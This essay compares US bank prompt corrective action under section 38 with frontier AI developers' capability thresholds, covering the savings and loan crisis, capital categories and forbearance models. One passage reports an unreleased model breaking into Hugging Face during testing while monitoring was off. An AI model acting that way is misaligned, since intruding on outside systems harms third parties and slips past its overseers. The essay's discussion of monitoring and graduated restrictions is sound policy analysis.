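# Prompt Corrective Action in Banking as a Model for Graduated Restrictions on AI Development

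## Bank capital, delayed closures and AI developers' safety frameworks

Prompt corrective action is a scheme in United States law that requires bank supervisors to restrict a bank more severely as its capital falls. Congress enacted it in 1991, as section 38 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, after a decade in which regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open and taxpayers paid most of the cost. These graduated restrictions form a ladder. Each rung has a trigger, which is the measured value that moves a bank onto it, and a set of restrictions that then apply.

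The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have written somewhat similar rules for themselves, which require stronger safeguards once a model passes a given level of dangerous ability. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply prompt corrective action to these companies, and banks differ from AI developers in important ways. Still, bank regulators have about 35 years of experience with legally binding, stepwise restrictions, including failures as well as successes.

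### What capital absorbs

A bank might fund $100 million of loans with $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. The loans are its assets, the deposits are its debts, and the $8 million difference is its capital. Capital in this sense is not a store of cash. It shrinks whenever the loans lose value, because the bank still owes its depositors $92 million.

| $ millions | Assets | Deposits | Capital | Capital ratio |
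|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loss | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| After a loss of 5 | 95 | 92 | 3 | 3.2% |
| After a loss of 12 | 88 | 92 | −4 | below zero |

If a bank has $8 million in capital, its shareholders bear all of a $5 million loss. A $12 million loss would make the bank insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, and if it closed that day someone other than the shareholders would have to cover the remaining $4 million. The capital ratio (capital divided by total or risk-weighted assets) is therefore a rough guide to how large a loss the bank could take before becoming insolvent.

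A bank can lose money even when every borrower pays on time. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent. After market interest rates rise, the mortgage might be worth only $80,000, because a buyer could earn more elsewhere. The bank still owes depositors the $100,000 that funded the mortgage, so it has lost $20,000. Accounting rules determine whether that loss appears in the bank's accounts.

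### Why an insolvent bank can stay open

An insolvent bank can meet withdrawals as long as other people keep depositing money, and deposit insurance gives them little reason to stop. The insurer promises to repay each depositor up to a limit, which Congress raised from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980. Depositors below the limit lose nothing if the bank fails, so they don't need to study its capital. Most failing firms close when lenders refuse them money, but responsibility for closing a failing bank falls largely to its supervisor.

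Insurance also changes the owners' incentives. In the last row of the table, the shareholders have already lost everything. A large gamble could restore their stake if it succeeds, and the insurer bears the loss if it fails. Insured institutions tend to take more risk than they otherwise would, which economists call moral hazard, and this tendency is probably strongest in a bank with no capital left.

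A supervisor who knows that a bank is weak may still choose to wait, which is called forbearance. Waiting can make sense because asset prices sometimes recover, closure obliges the insurer to pay at once, and a bank that regains its solvency may cost the insurer nothing. The risk is that the bank may add to its losses in the meantime.

### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, used short-term deposits to fund long-term, fixed-rate home loans. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages kept earning the same rates. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. According to FDIC figures, 415 thrifts with $220 billion of assets were insolvent by the end of 1982 based on tangible capital, which excludes intangible assets. The industry's tangible capital had fallen from 5.3 percent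 of assets to 0.5 percent in two years.

A national commission later estimated that closing those thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem, and many officials believed the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell.

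So the thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, relaxed the standard that they were failing to meet. It cut the net worth it required from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. It let thrifts spread certain losses on the sale of assets over ten years and treat the part not yet deducted as an asset. It was also generous in its treatment of goodwill. In the mortgage example above, a healthy thrift that took over the $80,000 loan and the $100,000 deposit would record the $20,000 shortfall as goodwill, an asset that counted towards capital. From July 1982 it could write that asset off over as long as 40 years. By December 1983 goodwill amounted to $22 billion, or 67 percent of the industry's capital as the Board measured it.

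The effect on the numbers was enormous. At the end of 1984, 695 thrifts with $360 billion of assets were insolvent on tangible capital. Under the Board's own accounting rules there were 71, with $14.8 billion. And because the Board had tied its enforcement to its own figure, it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent by the laxer standard before it could act. (The insurer did not have enough money to close even the 71.)

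The bet on lower interest rates partly succeeded when rates fell sharply in 1983 and many traditional thrifts returned to profit. But thrifts that were insolvent on tangible capital still held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and the Board let them grow along with the rest of the industry. Total thrift assets rose by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985. New federal and state laws had allowed thrifts to take on riskier business, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project, and examination was at its weakest in these years. When overbuilt property markets fell, especially in the Southwest, thrifts suffered a second, much larger round of losses.

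*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by FDIC staff members Curry and Shibut, counts 1,043 thrift failures between 1986 and 1995 and puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers bore $124 billion and the thrift industry $29 billion. The FDIC's history gives a slightly higher figure of about $160 billion, from an audit by the General Accounting Office.

It is harder to say how much of this cost was due to delay. Comparing the $25 billion of 1983 with the final $153 billion exaggerates it, since the later figure includes thrifts that were still solvent in 1982 and failed when the property market fell. In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office tried to isolate the cost of delay. According to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*, it attributed $66 billion of a $127 billion bill to the failure to close thrifts as soon as they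 became insolvent. A critic objected that the office had simply subtracted each thrift's book value at insolvency from the eventual cost. American Banker's *Budget office took pains in estimating bailout* replied that the staff memorandum had expressly rejected that calculation. The estimate is approximate, because its 1,130 thrifts included some that the office only expected the government to resolve that year, but it seems fair to read it as attributing around half of the bill to delay.

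Part of this delay was involuntary, because regulators lacked the money to close insolvent thrifts in time. Curry and Shibut list the late funding of the insurer among the causes of the crisis. A rule that requires closure is of limited use if the insurer cannot pay depositors.

Congress abolished the thrift insurer in 1989 and began paying for the cleanup with tax money. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act followed in December 1991. It let the FDIC borrow from the Treasury, required it to resolve failed banks by the least costly method, and introduced prompt corrective action, which took away much of the supervisor's freedom to wait. As a bank's capital ratio falls through a series of legal categories, restrictions that were optional become mandatory.

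Prompt corrective action relies chiefly on capital, which is only one of the things US supervisors assess. Examiners give every bank a CAMELS rating, named for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and assign an overall score on the same scale, using financial ratios and their judgement from inspections. A bank with an overall score of 3 has real weaknesses but only a remote chance of failure, while one rated 5 will probably fail without outside help. Supervisors share the rating with the bank's top management but not the public, since news of a downgrade might start a run.

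### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's safety framework is its published rules on which safeguards apply at which level of model capability. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework, or a law, calls for new safeguards.

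OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example, although the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

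A model reaches "High" when it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have security controls in place while it develops the model and strong safeguards before it releases it. A model reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2025 text also calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

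The two thresholds thus apply at different points in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means that a company's own staff use the model, for example to write code, and external deployment means that customers can use it. A model can be dangerous before customers have it. During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A safeguard that depends on an estimate of a model's capability fails if the estimate is too low. Monitoring was not running on this model because, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, as the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged.

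OpenAI acted earlier with a different model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements while it continued testing. OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at that level only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so some restrictions took effect on suspicion alone. The restrictions also increased computing needs. Constantin reports that the new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds roughly 20 percent.

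A capital ratio measures a bank's cushion against loss, whereas a capability threshold describes how dangerous a model could be and leaves the equivalent of the cushion, the quality of the safeguards, to a separate assessment. The two systems also differ in who makes the decision. Under the OpenAI framework, an internal group of company leaders makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The company that would be restricted therefore decides whether its own model has met the threshold, and it can also change the threshold. Thrift supervision in the 1980s had a milder form of this problem, since thrifts owned the regional banks whose staff supervised them.

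In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations as common benchmarks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on the news site TechCrunch, reports Pachocki's admission that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures,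 which come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also illustrates the difficulty of timing. It classes a model as Critical in self-improvement if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, which it labels a leading indicator, or if the model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months, which it labels a lagging indicator. A leading indicator moves early enough for action to change the outcome, while a lagging one moves only after the underlying condition has changed. A developer that waited for the lagging indicator would let months of accelerated progress pass before acting, much as the Bank Board waited for insolvencies to appear in its own accounts.

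## What US law requires as a bank's capital falls

Section 38 sorts every bank with insured deposits into one of five categories according to its capital. Congress set the duties for each category and let three supervisors set most of the capital thresholds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined its system, and the FDIC supervises most other state-chartered banks. *Title 12—Banks and Banking* of the U.S. Code requires all three to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, from which the FDIC repays depositors.

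Some of the restrictions are mandatory. Once a bank meets the trigger, the law either imposes them or requires the supervisor to do so. Others are discretionary, so the supervisor may decide whether to impose them. Much of section 38 falls between the two, requiring the supervisor to act but letting it choose the action.

### The five categories

Supervisors measure capital in several ways. A leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so it treats every asset alike. A risk-based ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. Certain loans on apartment buildings, for example, count for half. The definition of capital varies too. Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds some long-term debt that ranks behind depositors.

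The OCC and the Federal Reserve use the same thresholds. The OCC's are in *Prompt Corrective Action* and the Federal Reserve's are in *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, both in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The supplementary leverage ratio applies only to the largest banks and also counts some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet.

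| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1, risk-based | Common equity tier 1, risk-based | Leverage ratio | Supplementary leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | no test since April 2026 |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | 3% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% | below 3% |
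| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% | no test |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | | | | |

A bank must pass every test to hold one of the top two categories, so its weakest ratio determines its category. To count as well capitalized, it must also not be under a supervisor's order to maintain a particular level of capital.

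Having several capital categories does not guarantee that a bank will fall through them one at a time. The bank in the earlier example has $100 million of loans and $8 million of capital, all of it from ordinary shareholders. If half the loans count in full and half at 50 percent, its risk-weighted assets are $75 million, its risk-based ratios are 10.7 percent, and it is well capitalized. Now it loses $5 million on the loans that count in full. Its leverage ratio falls to 3.2 percent, which alone would make it undercapitalized. But its risk-based ratios fall to 4.3 percent, and because the total capital ratio is now below 6 percent, the bank is significantly undercapitalized. A single loss has moved it past two categories.

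The same bank would become critically undercapitalized after losing about $6.1 million, when it still had $1.9 million of capital. The trigger is deliberately set before capital runs out, because closing a bank at that point should cost the insurer little or nothing if the bank's accounts are accurate. Congress required supervisors to set this last trigger at no less than 2 percent of assets and, subject to that floor, no more than 65 percent of the minimum leverage requirement. With today's 4 percent minimum, they could choose anything from 2 to 2.6 percent, and they chose 2 percent.

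### Changes to leverage rules in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, the banks owned by the largest US banking groups needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 6 percent to count as well capitalized. Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) replaced that test from 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt the change from January. These banks now face a 3 percent minimum plus a buffer of up to one percentage point, depending on the parent group's importance to the financial system. A bank that falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses that tighten as its ratio falls, but it stays in the same capital category.

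The agencies argued that a high leverage requirement discourages banks from safe, low-return business, such as trading US government bonds, because it requires the same capital for every asset, however safe. They also expected the buffer to give "early warning" before the harsher consequences of prompt corrective action. Opponents replied that the change would make bank failures more likely and expose the insurance fund to losses. The agencies estimated that the change cut the tier 1 capital this standard requires of the groups' major banks by about 37 percent. OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025) points out that requirements on the parent groups fell by less than 2 percent, so most of the capital could not leave the groups.

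The early-warning argument seems only partly right. Limits on payouts now start before a bank falls to the 3 percent line, which is better than the earlier change of label, since that had few consequences. But the limits start at 4 percent at most, whereas the label used to change at 6 percent.

A qualifying bank with less than $10 billion in assets may report a single leverage ratio instead of calculating risk-based ratios. If it meets the standard for that ratio, it counts as meeting all the ratios for the well-capitalized category. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) announced that the standard would fall from 9 to 8 percent on 1 July 2026. A bank that temporarily falls short now has four quarters to recover instead of two. According to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026),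 it may use no more than eight of these recovery quarters in five years.

A change in the formula for risk-based capital can also move a bank between categories, even when the thresholds and the bank's loans stay the same. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced proposals to change how banks calculate this capital.

### What happens to an undercapitalized bank

The law bars all banks, including healthy ones, from paying dividends, buying back shares, or paying management fees to their controlling owners if doing so would leave the bank undercapitalized. The supervisor can make an exception for a buyback if the bank issues at least as much new stock and improves its finances.

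Section 38 adds no further automatic restrictions when a bank slips from well to adequately capitalized. The step matters mainly because other banking rules, such as those on deposits raised through brokers, favour the top category. The serious consequences begin when the bank becomes undercapitalized, and most of them need no order from the supervisor:

- The bank must submit a capital restoration plan, normally within 45 days.
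- Its average total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next, unless the supervisor has accepted the plan, the growth fits the plan, and the ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough.
- It needs approval to acquire another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

The growth limit addresses one of the worst features of the 1980s, when the Bank Board let insolvent thrifts expand.

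The plan must state how much capital the bank will have each year and which activities it will pursue. The supervisor may accept it only if it rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed, and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. Any company that controls the bank must also guarantee that the bank will comply with the plan. The law caps that guarantee at the smaller of 5 percent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized and the amount needed to restore its capital. A company that controls a bank with $95 million of assets could therefore owe up to $4.75 million beyond what it had already invested.

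The supervisor normally has 60 days to rule on a plan, so up to 105 days can pass between the bank's notice and a decision. The OCC can extend its own deadline. During that time the supervisor must monitor the bank closely. It may, but need not, impose any of the stronger measures designed for significantly undercapitalized banks if it considers them necessary.

A bank that submits no acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, receives the same treatment as a significantly undercapitalized bank, even if its capital has fallen no further. This gives the bank a reason to cooperate and lets the supervisor apply the stricter treatment without waiting for another loss.

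### Where the supervisor has to choose

Once a bank is significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one action from a statutory list. It can:

- make the bank raise capital by selling shares, or, if there are already legal grounds for a takeover, make it merge or accept a buyer;
- restrict its dealings with affiliated companies;
- cap the interest it pays on new deposits at local market rates;
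- limit its growth further or make it shrink;
- make it reduce or end activities that are too risky;
- order a new board election, dismiss directors or senior executives, or require it to hire qualified ones;
- bar deposits from other banks;
- stop its holding company from paying dividends without the Federal Reserve's approval;
- require the sale of a subsidiary, an affiliate or the bank itself;
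- require something else that would serve the law's purpose better.

That last item makes the list almost open-ended, so Congress added a presumption in favour of three of the measures: new capital (through a share sale or a merger), limits on dealings with affiliates, and the cap on deposit rates. The supervisor must take all three unless it determines in writing that they would not further the purpose of section 38, so a supervisor who prefers to wait has to explain why.

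The limits on executive pay, by contrast, take effect automatically. The bank needs the supervisor's written approval to pay a senior executive a bonus, or a salary above that person's average over the 12 months before the bank became undercapitalized. The supervisor may not give that approval if the bank has failed to submit an acceptable plan. Pay limits give managers a personal reason to fix the bank's capital quickly, which may be why Congress did not leave the limits to negotiation.

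The supervisor may require a bank to dismiss managers but does not have to. It can require this only for managers who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized, which protects anyone who arrived shortly before then or came later to rescue the bank. A dismissed manager has ten days to ask for reinstatement and must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank's ability to recover.

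Before using most of these discretionary powers, the OCC sends the bank a notice and normally allows at least 14 days for a reply. It can issue an order without notice when it needs to act immediately, and that order stays in force during any appeal unless the OCC suspends it. A bank that does not reply to a notice has legally consented to the order. If it then disobeys the order, the OCC can go to court or impose fines.

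Two cases from 2026 show these powers in use. In September the FDIC found Old Glory Bank, an online bank that markets itself as "pro-America", significantly undercapitalized and directed it to take immediate corrective action (Jarvis 2026, *FDIC Orders 'Pro-America' Online Bank To Shore Up Finances*). According to Berry (2026, *Old Glory Bank is 'severely undercapitalized,' FDIC says*), the bank had failed to respond to an earlier warning about its capital. In July the Federal Reserve took prompt corrective action against Small Business Bank in Kansas, the third enforcement action against the bank since 2023 (Campbell 2026, *Fed warns that Kansas bank 'significantly undercapitalized'*). Section 38 sets a minimum response and leaves supervisors' other powers intact, so they can act sooner.

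### The deadline for closing a bank

At or below 2 percent tangible equity, a bank needs the FDIC's written permission for most decisions that could worsen its condition. These include major transactions outside its usual business, loans for highly leveraged deals, excessive pay, and deposit rates well above the local market. It also needs permission to materially change its accounting methods, which is sensible because generous accounting had made insolvent thrifts look solvent. After 60 days it must stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt, which ranks behind deposits, unless the FDIC grants an exception.

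Within 90 days the supervisor must appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell or liquidate it. If the FDIC agrees, the supervisor may instead appoint a conservator, who runs the bank and tries to preserve its value. The supervisor may take some other action instead if it determines that this would better serve the purpose of section 38, documents its reasons and gets the FDIC's agreement. That permission lapses after at most another 90 days, and the supervisor must then make a new determination or appoint a receiver or conservator.

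Such renewals are normally limited. The supervisor must appoint a receiver if the bank's average capital is still at or below the trigger during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank became critically undercapitalized. The "90-day" deadline can therefore stretch to about a year, including that quarter.

Even then one exception remains, and its conditions are strict. The supervisor, with the FDIC's agreement, must find that the bank:

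- has positive net worth;
- has substantially complied with an approved plan that requires its capital to keep improving;
- is profitable, or has rising earnings that the supervisor expects to last;
- is reducing the share of its loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

The head of the supervising agency and the FDIC's chairperson must also both certify that the bank is viable and not expected to fail. If the bank then fails, they will find it hard to blame anyone else.

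The FDIC's part in all this is easy to overlook. A supervisor may have reasons to wait, such as embarrassment over its own earlier work or pressure from local politicians, but it needs the consent of the agency whose fund would pay for a failure. (When the FDIC is itself the supervisor, this check largely disappears.)

However, these deadlines start when a bank's capital ratio falls, not when the bank becomes insolvent. They help little if the ratio falls late, as it did in many later failures.

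### Treating a bank as weaker than its capital suggests

Section 38 also gives supervisors a limited power to act on grounds other than capital. After giving a bank notice and a chance for a hearing, a supervisor can treat it as roughly one category lower if it is in an unsafe or unsound condition, or if it has failed to correct a less-than-satisfactory examination rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. The Federal Reserve's version adds sensitivity to market risk, which covers losses from changes in interest rates, while the OCC's does not.

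The effect of reclassification depends on the bank's current category. A well-capitalized bank becomes adequately capitalized. An adequately capitalized bank may face some of the restrictions on undercapitalized banks, such as the growth limit, though not the capital restoration plan. An undercapitalized bank may face the measures for significantly undercapitalized ones. But the supervisor may not reclassify a significantly undercapitalized bank as critically undercapitalized, so the 90-day deadline for closing a bank depends only on its capital, however badly it is run.

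Congress made different choices for other financial institutions. The law lets the regulator of housing-finance companies such as Fannie Mae reclassify a significantly undercapitalized firm as critically undercapitalized. For credit unions, Congress required a scheme comparable to section 38 but added a safeguard against casual reclassification. Only the regulator's board may reclassify a credit union, and it may not delegate that power or use it for reasons other than safety and soundness.

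In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC issued a rule that may affect how supervisors use this power. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice" under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the general enforcement law from which section 38 borrows the phrase. Under OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a practice must depart from accepted standards of prudence, and it must also have caused material financial harm, be likely to do so, or present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Financial harm covers every component of the CAMELS rating except management. The agencies declined to put numbers on "likely" or "material", according to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*. It is unclear how far the rule narrows reclassification, because reclassification based on examination ratings has its own test.

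Several commenters argued that weak policies and procedures are leading indicators of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match supervisors' experience (Federal Register, 2026). AI safety frameworks consist largely of policies and procedures, so anyone who wants to restrict a developer because its internal controls look poor should expect the same objection.

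The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Bank Supervision* (2024) recommends that Congress consider requiring early action based on signs such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. Section 39 of the same act already lets supervisors demand a correction plan from a bank that breaches standards on operations, pay or earnings, and requires them to issue an order if the bank submits no acceptable plan or fails to carry it out. In 2010 Congress also told the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large banking groups, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed such rules in 2012 but never finished them.

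### The review after a large loss

Section 38 also requires a review of the supervising agency when a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has six months from the time the loss becomes apparent to report on why it occurred. The report must examine how the agency supervised the bank, including how it applied section 38, and recommend ways to prevent similar losses. The agency must release the report on request, with narrow exceptions. GAO then reviews the reports and recommends improvements to supervision.

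Congress has adjusted the size of loss that triggers a review to suit the inspectors general's workload. The threshold was originally the greater of $25 million or 2 percent of the bank's assets. It rose to $200 million for 2010 and 2011, then fell in steps. It can rise to $75 million for a year if an inspector general expects more than 30 reviews. For smaller losses, inspectors general check twice a year for unusual circumstances that warrant a closer review.

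The duty arises only when the fund loses money. A bank that came close to failing and then recovered would not trigger it, even if its supervisor had ignored every warning. A version for AI would probably also need to require reviews of near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), because a near miss might be the only warning before a disaster.

### Choices that a copy would face

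Banks calculate their own capital ratios, as AI developers assess their own models, but banks must follow accounting rules they did not write. Congress specified in the U.S. Code section *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements* that these rules should reflect capital accurately and facilitate prompt corrective action. Examiners check the figures on site. A system of graduated AI restrictions that relied on developers' evaluations would also need a common method of measurement and outsiders with enough access to verify the results.

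A bank's capital category takes effect on the most recent of three dates: when its quarterly financial report is due, when it receives an examination report, or when its supervisor notifies it in writing. A bank can therefore enter a lower category on a filing date without anyone deciding to put it there. Between reports, it has 15 days to tell the OCC about any material event that would lower its category, and the OCC then decides whether to move it. Quarterly reports might suit AI developers poorly, since a new model can be much more capable than the last one. A duty to report particular events, such as a surprising test result, would probably matter more.

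The restrictions that apply to banks automatically, such as bans on dividends, growth or bonuses, are easy to write in advance and make sense for almost any weak bank. The supervisor decides on measures that require knowledge of the particular bank, such as replacing its managers or selling a subsidiary. Designers of graduated AI restrictions could divide them in the same way, but they would first have to find some that are as simple and widely suitable as a ban on dividends.

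A bank that raises new capital can return to a higher category with its next quarterly report, but some obligations last longer, which makes it harder to escape restrictions with one good quarter. Its parent's guarantee continues until the bank has been adequately capitalized for four consecutive quarters. A supervisor's order stays in place until the supervisor changes or withdraws it, and if that order sets a specific capital level, the bank cannot count as well capitalized however high its ratios are.

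An AI developer would find it harder than a bank to get restrictions lifted. A bank moves up a category by rebuilding the capital whose loss triggered the restrictions, but a model that can break into well-defended computer systems will not become less capable after a year of good conduct. Its developer could delete the model or show that its safeguards had improved. Better safeguards would not lift the restrictions if capability were the only trigger, so a workable system would have to measure safeguards as well.

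## The case for restrictions that take effect automatically

Section 38 grew out of a plan called structured early intervention and resolution, which the economists George Benston and George Kaufman published in 1988. Resolution means selling, merging or liquidating a failing bank. As Benston and Kaufman explain in *Deposit insurance reform in the FDIC Improvement Act* (1998), the plan aimed to treat banks the way banks treat their own borrowers. A business loan usually carries conditions that let the lender step in when the borrower weakens. Insured depositors have no reason to demand such conditions, so the supervisor would impose them instead, at capital levels known in advance.

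The 1991 law kept this structure but set much lower triggers. The table compares the plan with the leverage ratios regulators adopted in 1992.

| | 1988 plan | 1992 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10% or more | 5% or more |
| First warning | 6% to 10% | 4% to 5% |
| Mandatory restrictions | below 6% | below 4% |
| Mandatory closure or sale | below 3% | 2% or less |
| How to value capital | market prices | the bank's accounts |

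The bank in the earlier example, with $8 million of capital and $100 million of loans, is well capitalized under today's rules. Under the 1988 plan, its supervisor could have limited its growth, stopped its dividends and asked for a plan to raise capital. Benston and Kaufman chose 10 percent as the threshold because finance companies and insurers, which had no government guarantee to reassure lenders, generally held 10 to 25 percent. Banks had let their capital fall to about 6 percent. Valuing capital at market prices would also have exposed the thrifts' losses on old mortgages as soon as interest rates rose.

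Benston and Kaufman blame the regulators for the weaker version. The banking agencies opposed the plan because it reduced their freedom, got Congress to soften it, and then set thresholds that nearly every bank could meet. Congress asked for estimates of market value where "feasible and practical", and the agencies decided that such estimates were neither. An early draft would have made the Federal Reserve share the insurer's losses on any bank that failed after borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Under the final law, the Federal Reserve risks little more than some interest income.

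The two economists were defending their own plan, but the figures partly support them. At the end of 1997, the FDIC regarded 71 commercial banks as problem institutions, while only 17 of the banks it insured were undercapitalized. An AI law that required action but let a reluctant agency choose the triggers could have the same weakness.

### Why a supervisor would rather wait

A supervisor who closes a bank today takes the blame for a visible loss, while one who waits may have moved to another job by the time the bank fails. Politicians can also press supervisors to wait. During the thrift crisis, thrifts and their main trade association increased their contributions to members of Congress to keep troubled institutions open.

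The bank's owners can anticipate this reluctance. Mailath and Mester's *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure* (1994) models this as a game between a bank and its supervisor, and the lecture slides *Economics of Banking* (2023) give a simple version. The bank invests deposits in two rounds, each time choosing either a safe project or a risky one that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. After the first choice, the supervisor sees which project the bank picked and decides whether to close the bank. The supervisor pays for both depositors' losses and the cost of closure.

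As a hypothetical example, suppose the bank invests $100 million in each round. The safe project always earns $5 million. The risky project has an 80 percent chance of earning $20 million and otherwise loses everything. Closing the bank costs the supervisor $30 million on top of any losses to depositors.

| Sequence | Owners' expected gain | Supervisor's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risky project, then closure | $16 million | $50 million |
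| Risky project twice | $25.6 million | $44.4 million |
| Safe project, then risky | $20 million | $25 million |

Once the bank has chosen the risky project, closing the bank would cost the supervisor $50 million and leaving it open would cost an expected $44.4 million, so the supervisor leaves it open. The owners expect this, so they gamble twice. If the law instead required the supervisor to close any bank that gambled in the first round, the owners would earn $16 million by gambling and $20 million by starting with the safe project. They would start with the safe project, and the supervisor's expected cost would fall to $25 million without any early closure. A mere promise to be strict would not achieve this, because the owners know that the supervisor will prefer to wait when the time comes (economists call this a time-consistency problem).

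This is probably the best argument for a mandatory rule, since the rule helps by changing behaviour before the trigger is met. However, the supervisor in the game sees the gamble immediately, while a rule based on capital may detect it only after the bank has lost money.

Benston and Kaufman defend closing a bank while it still has capital against the possible objection that this takes shareholders' property. They argue that the owners would receive whatever remained after the debts, and that owners who thought the bank was worth more could have put in new money before it reached the trigger. They also argue that supervisors are more willing to impose gradual sanctions than a single severe one, which makes gradual sanctions more credible.

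In the model in *Bank Capital Forbearance*, less credible supervisors intervene in more banks, because owners feel less pressure to raise capital themselves. If the government can afford only a few interventions, each bank also has less reason to raise capital when others don't, and forbearance can become extreme. *Too many to fail* (2007), a Bank of England working paper, finds that when many banks fail at once, the regulator's best choice at that point is to rescue some or all of them. A rule is therefore hardest to keep in a widespread crisis. The 1991 law did not entirely solve this problem, since it gives regulators wide discretion over how to resolve banks at the least cost, as *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes.

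### When waiting is the better policy

Forbearance is sometimes justified. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) models businesses that borrow from banks for long-term projects and pledge property as collateral. If property prices collapse, the projects are still worth finishing, but the borrowers can walk away without losing much. Depositors would want their money back at once, which would force the banks to liquidate good projects. Deposit insurance can prevent this if taxpayers agree to provide it.

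Taxpayers will agree only if the premiums they collect in good times cover what they expect to pay in bad ones. If a collapse is unlikely, the premiums are enough and the regulator should let the projects continue. If a collapse is likely, taxpayers rarely collect the premiums, and the regulator has to liquidate some projects to limit what taxpayers pay.

Under the paper's conditions, the best policy depends on the probability of a collapse in property prices. Suppose a project lasts two periods and grows by 10 percent in each, prices may collapse for good in either period, and liquidation costs nothing. Forbearance is always best if the chance of a collapse is below about 9 percent per period. Above about 15 percent, the regulator should liquidate at least part of the projects as soon as prices collapse. Between these figures, it should do so only after a collapse in the second period, because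 projects hit in the first still have time to grow.

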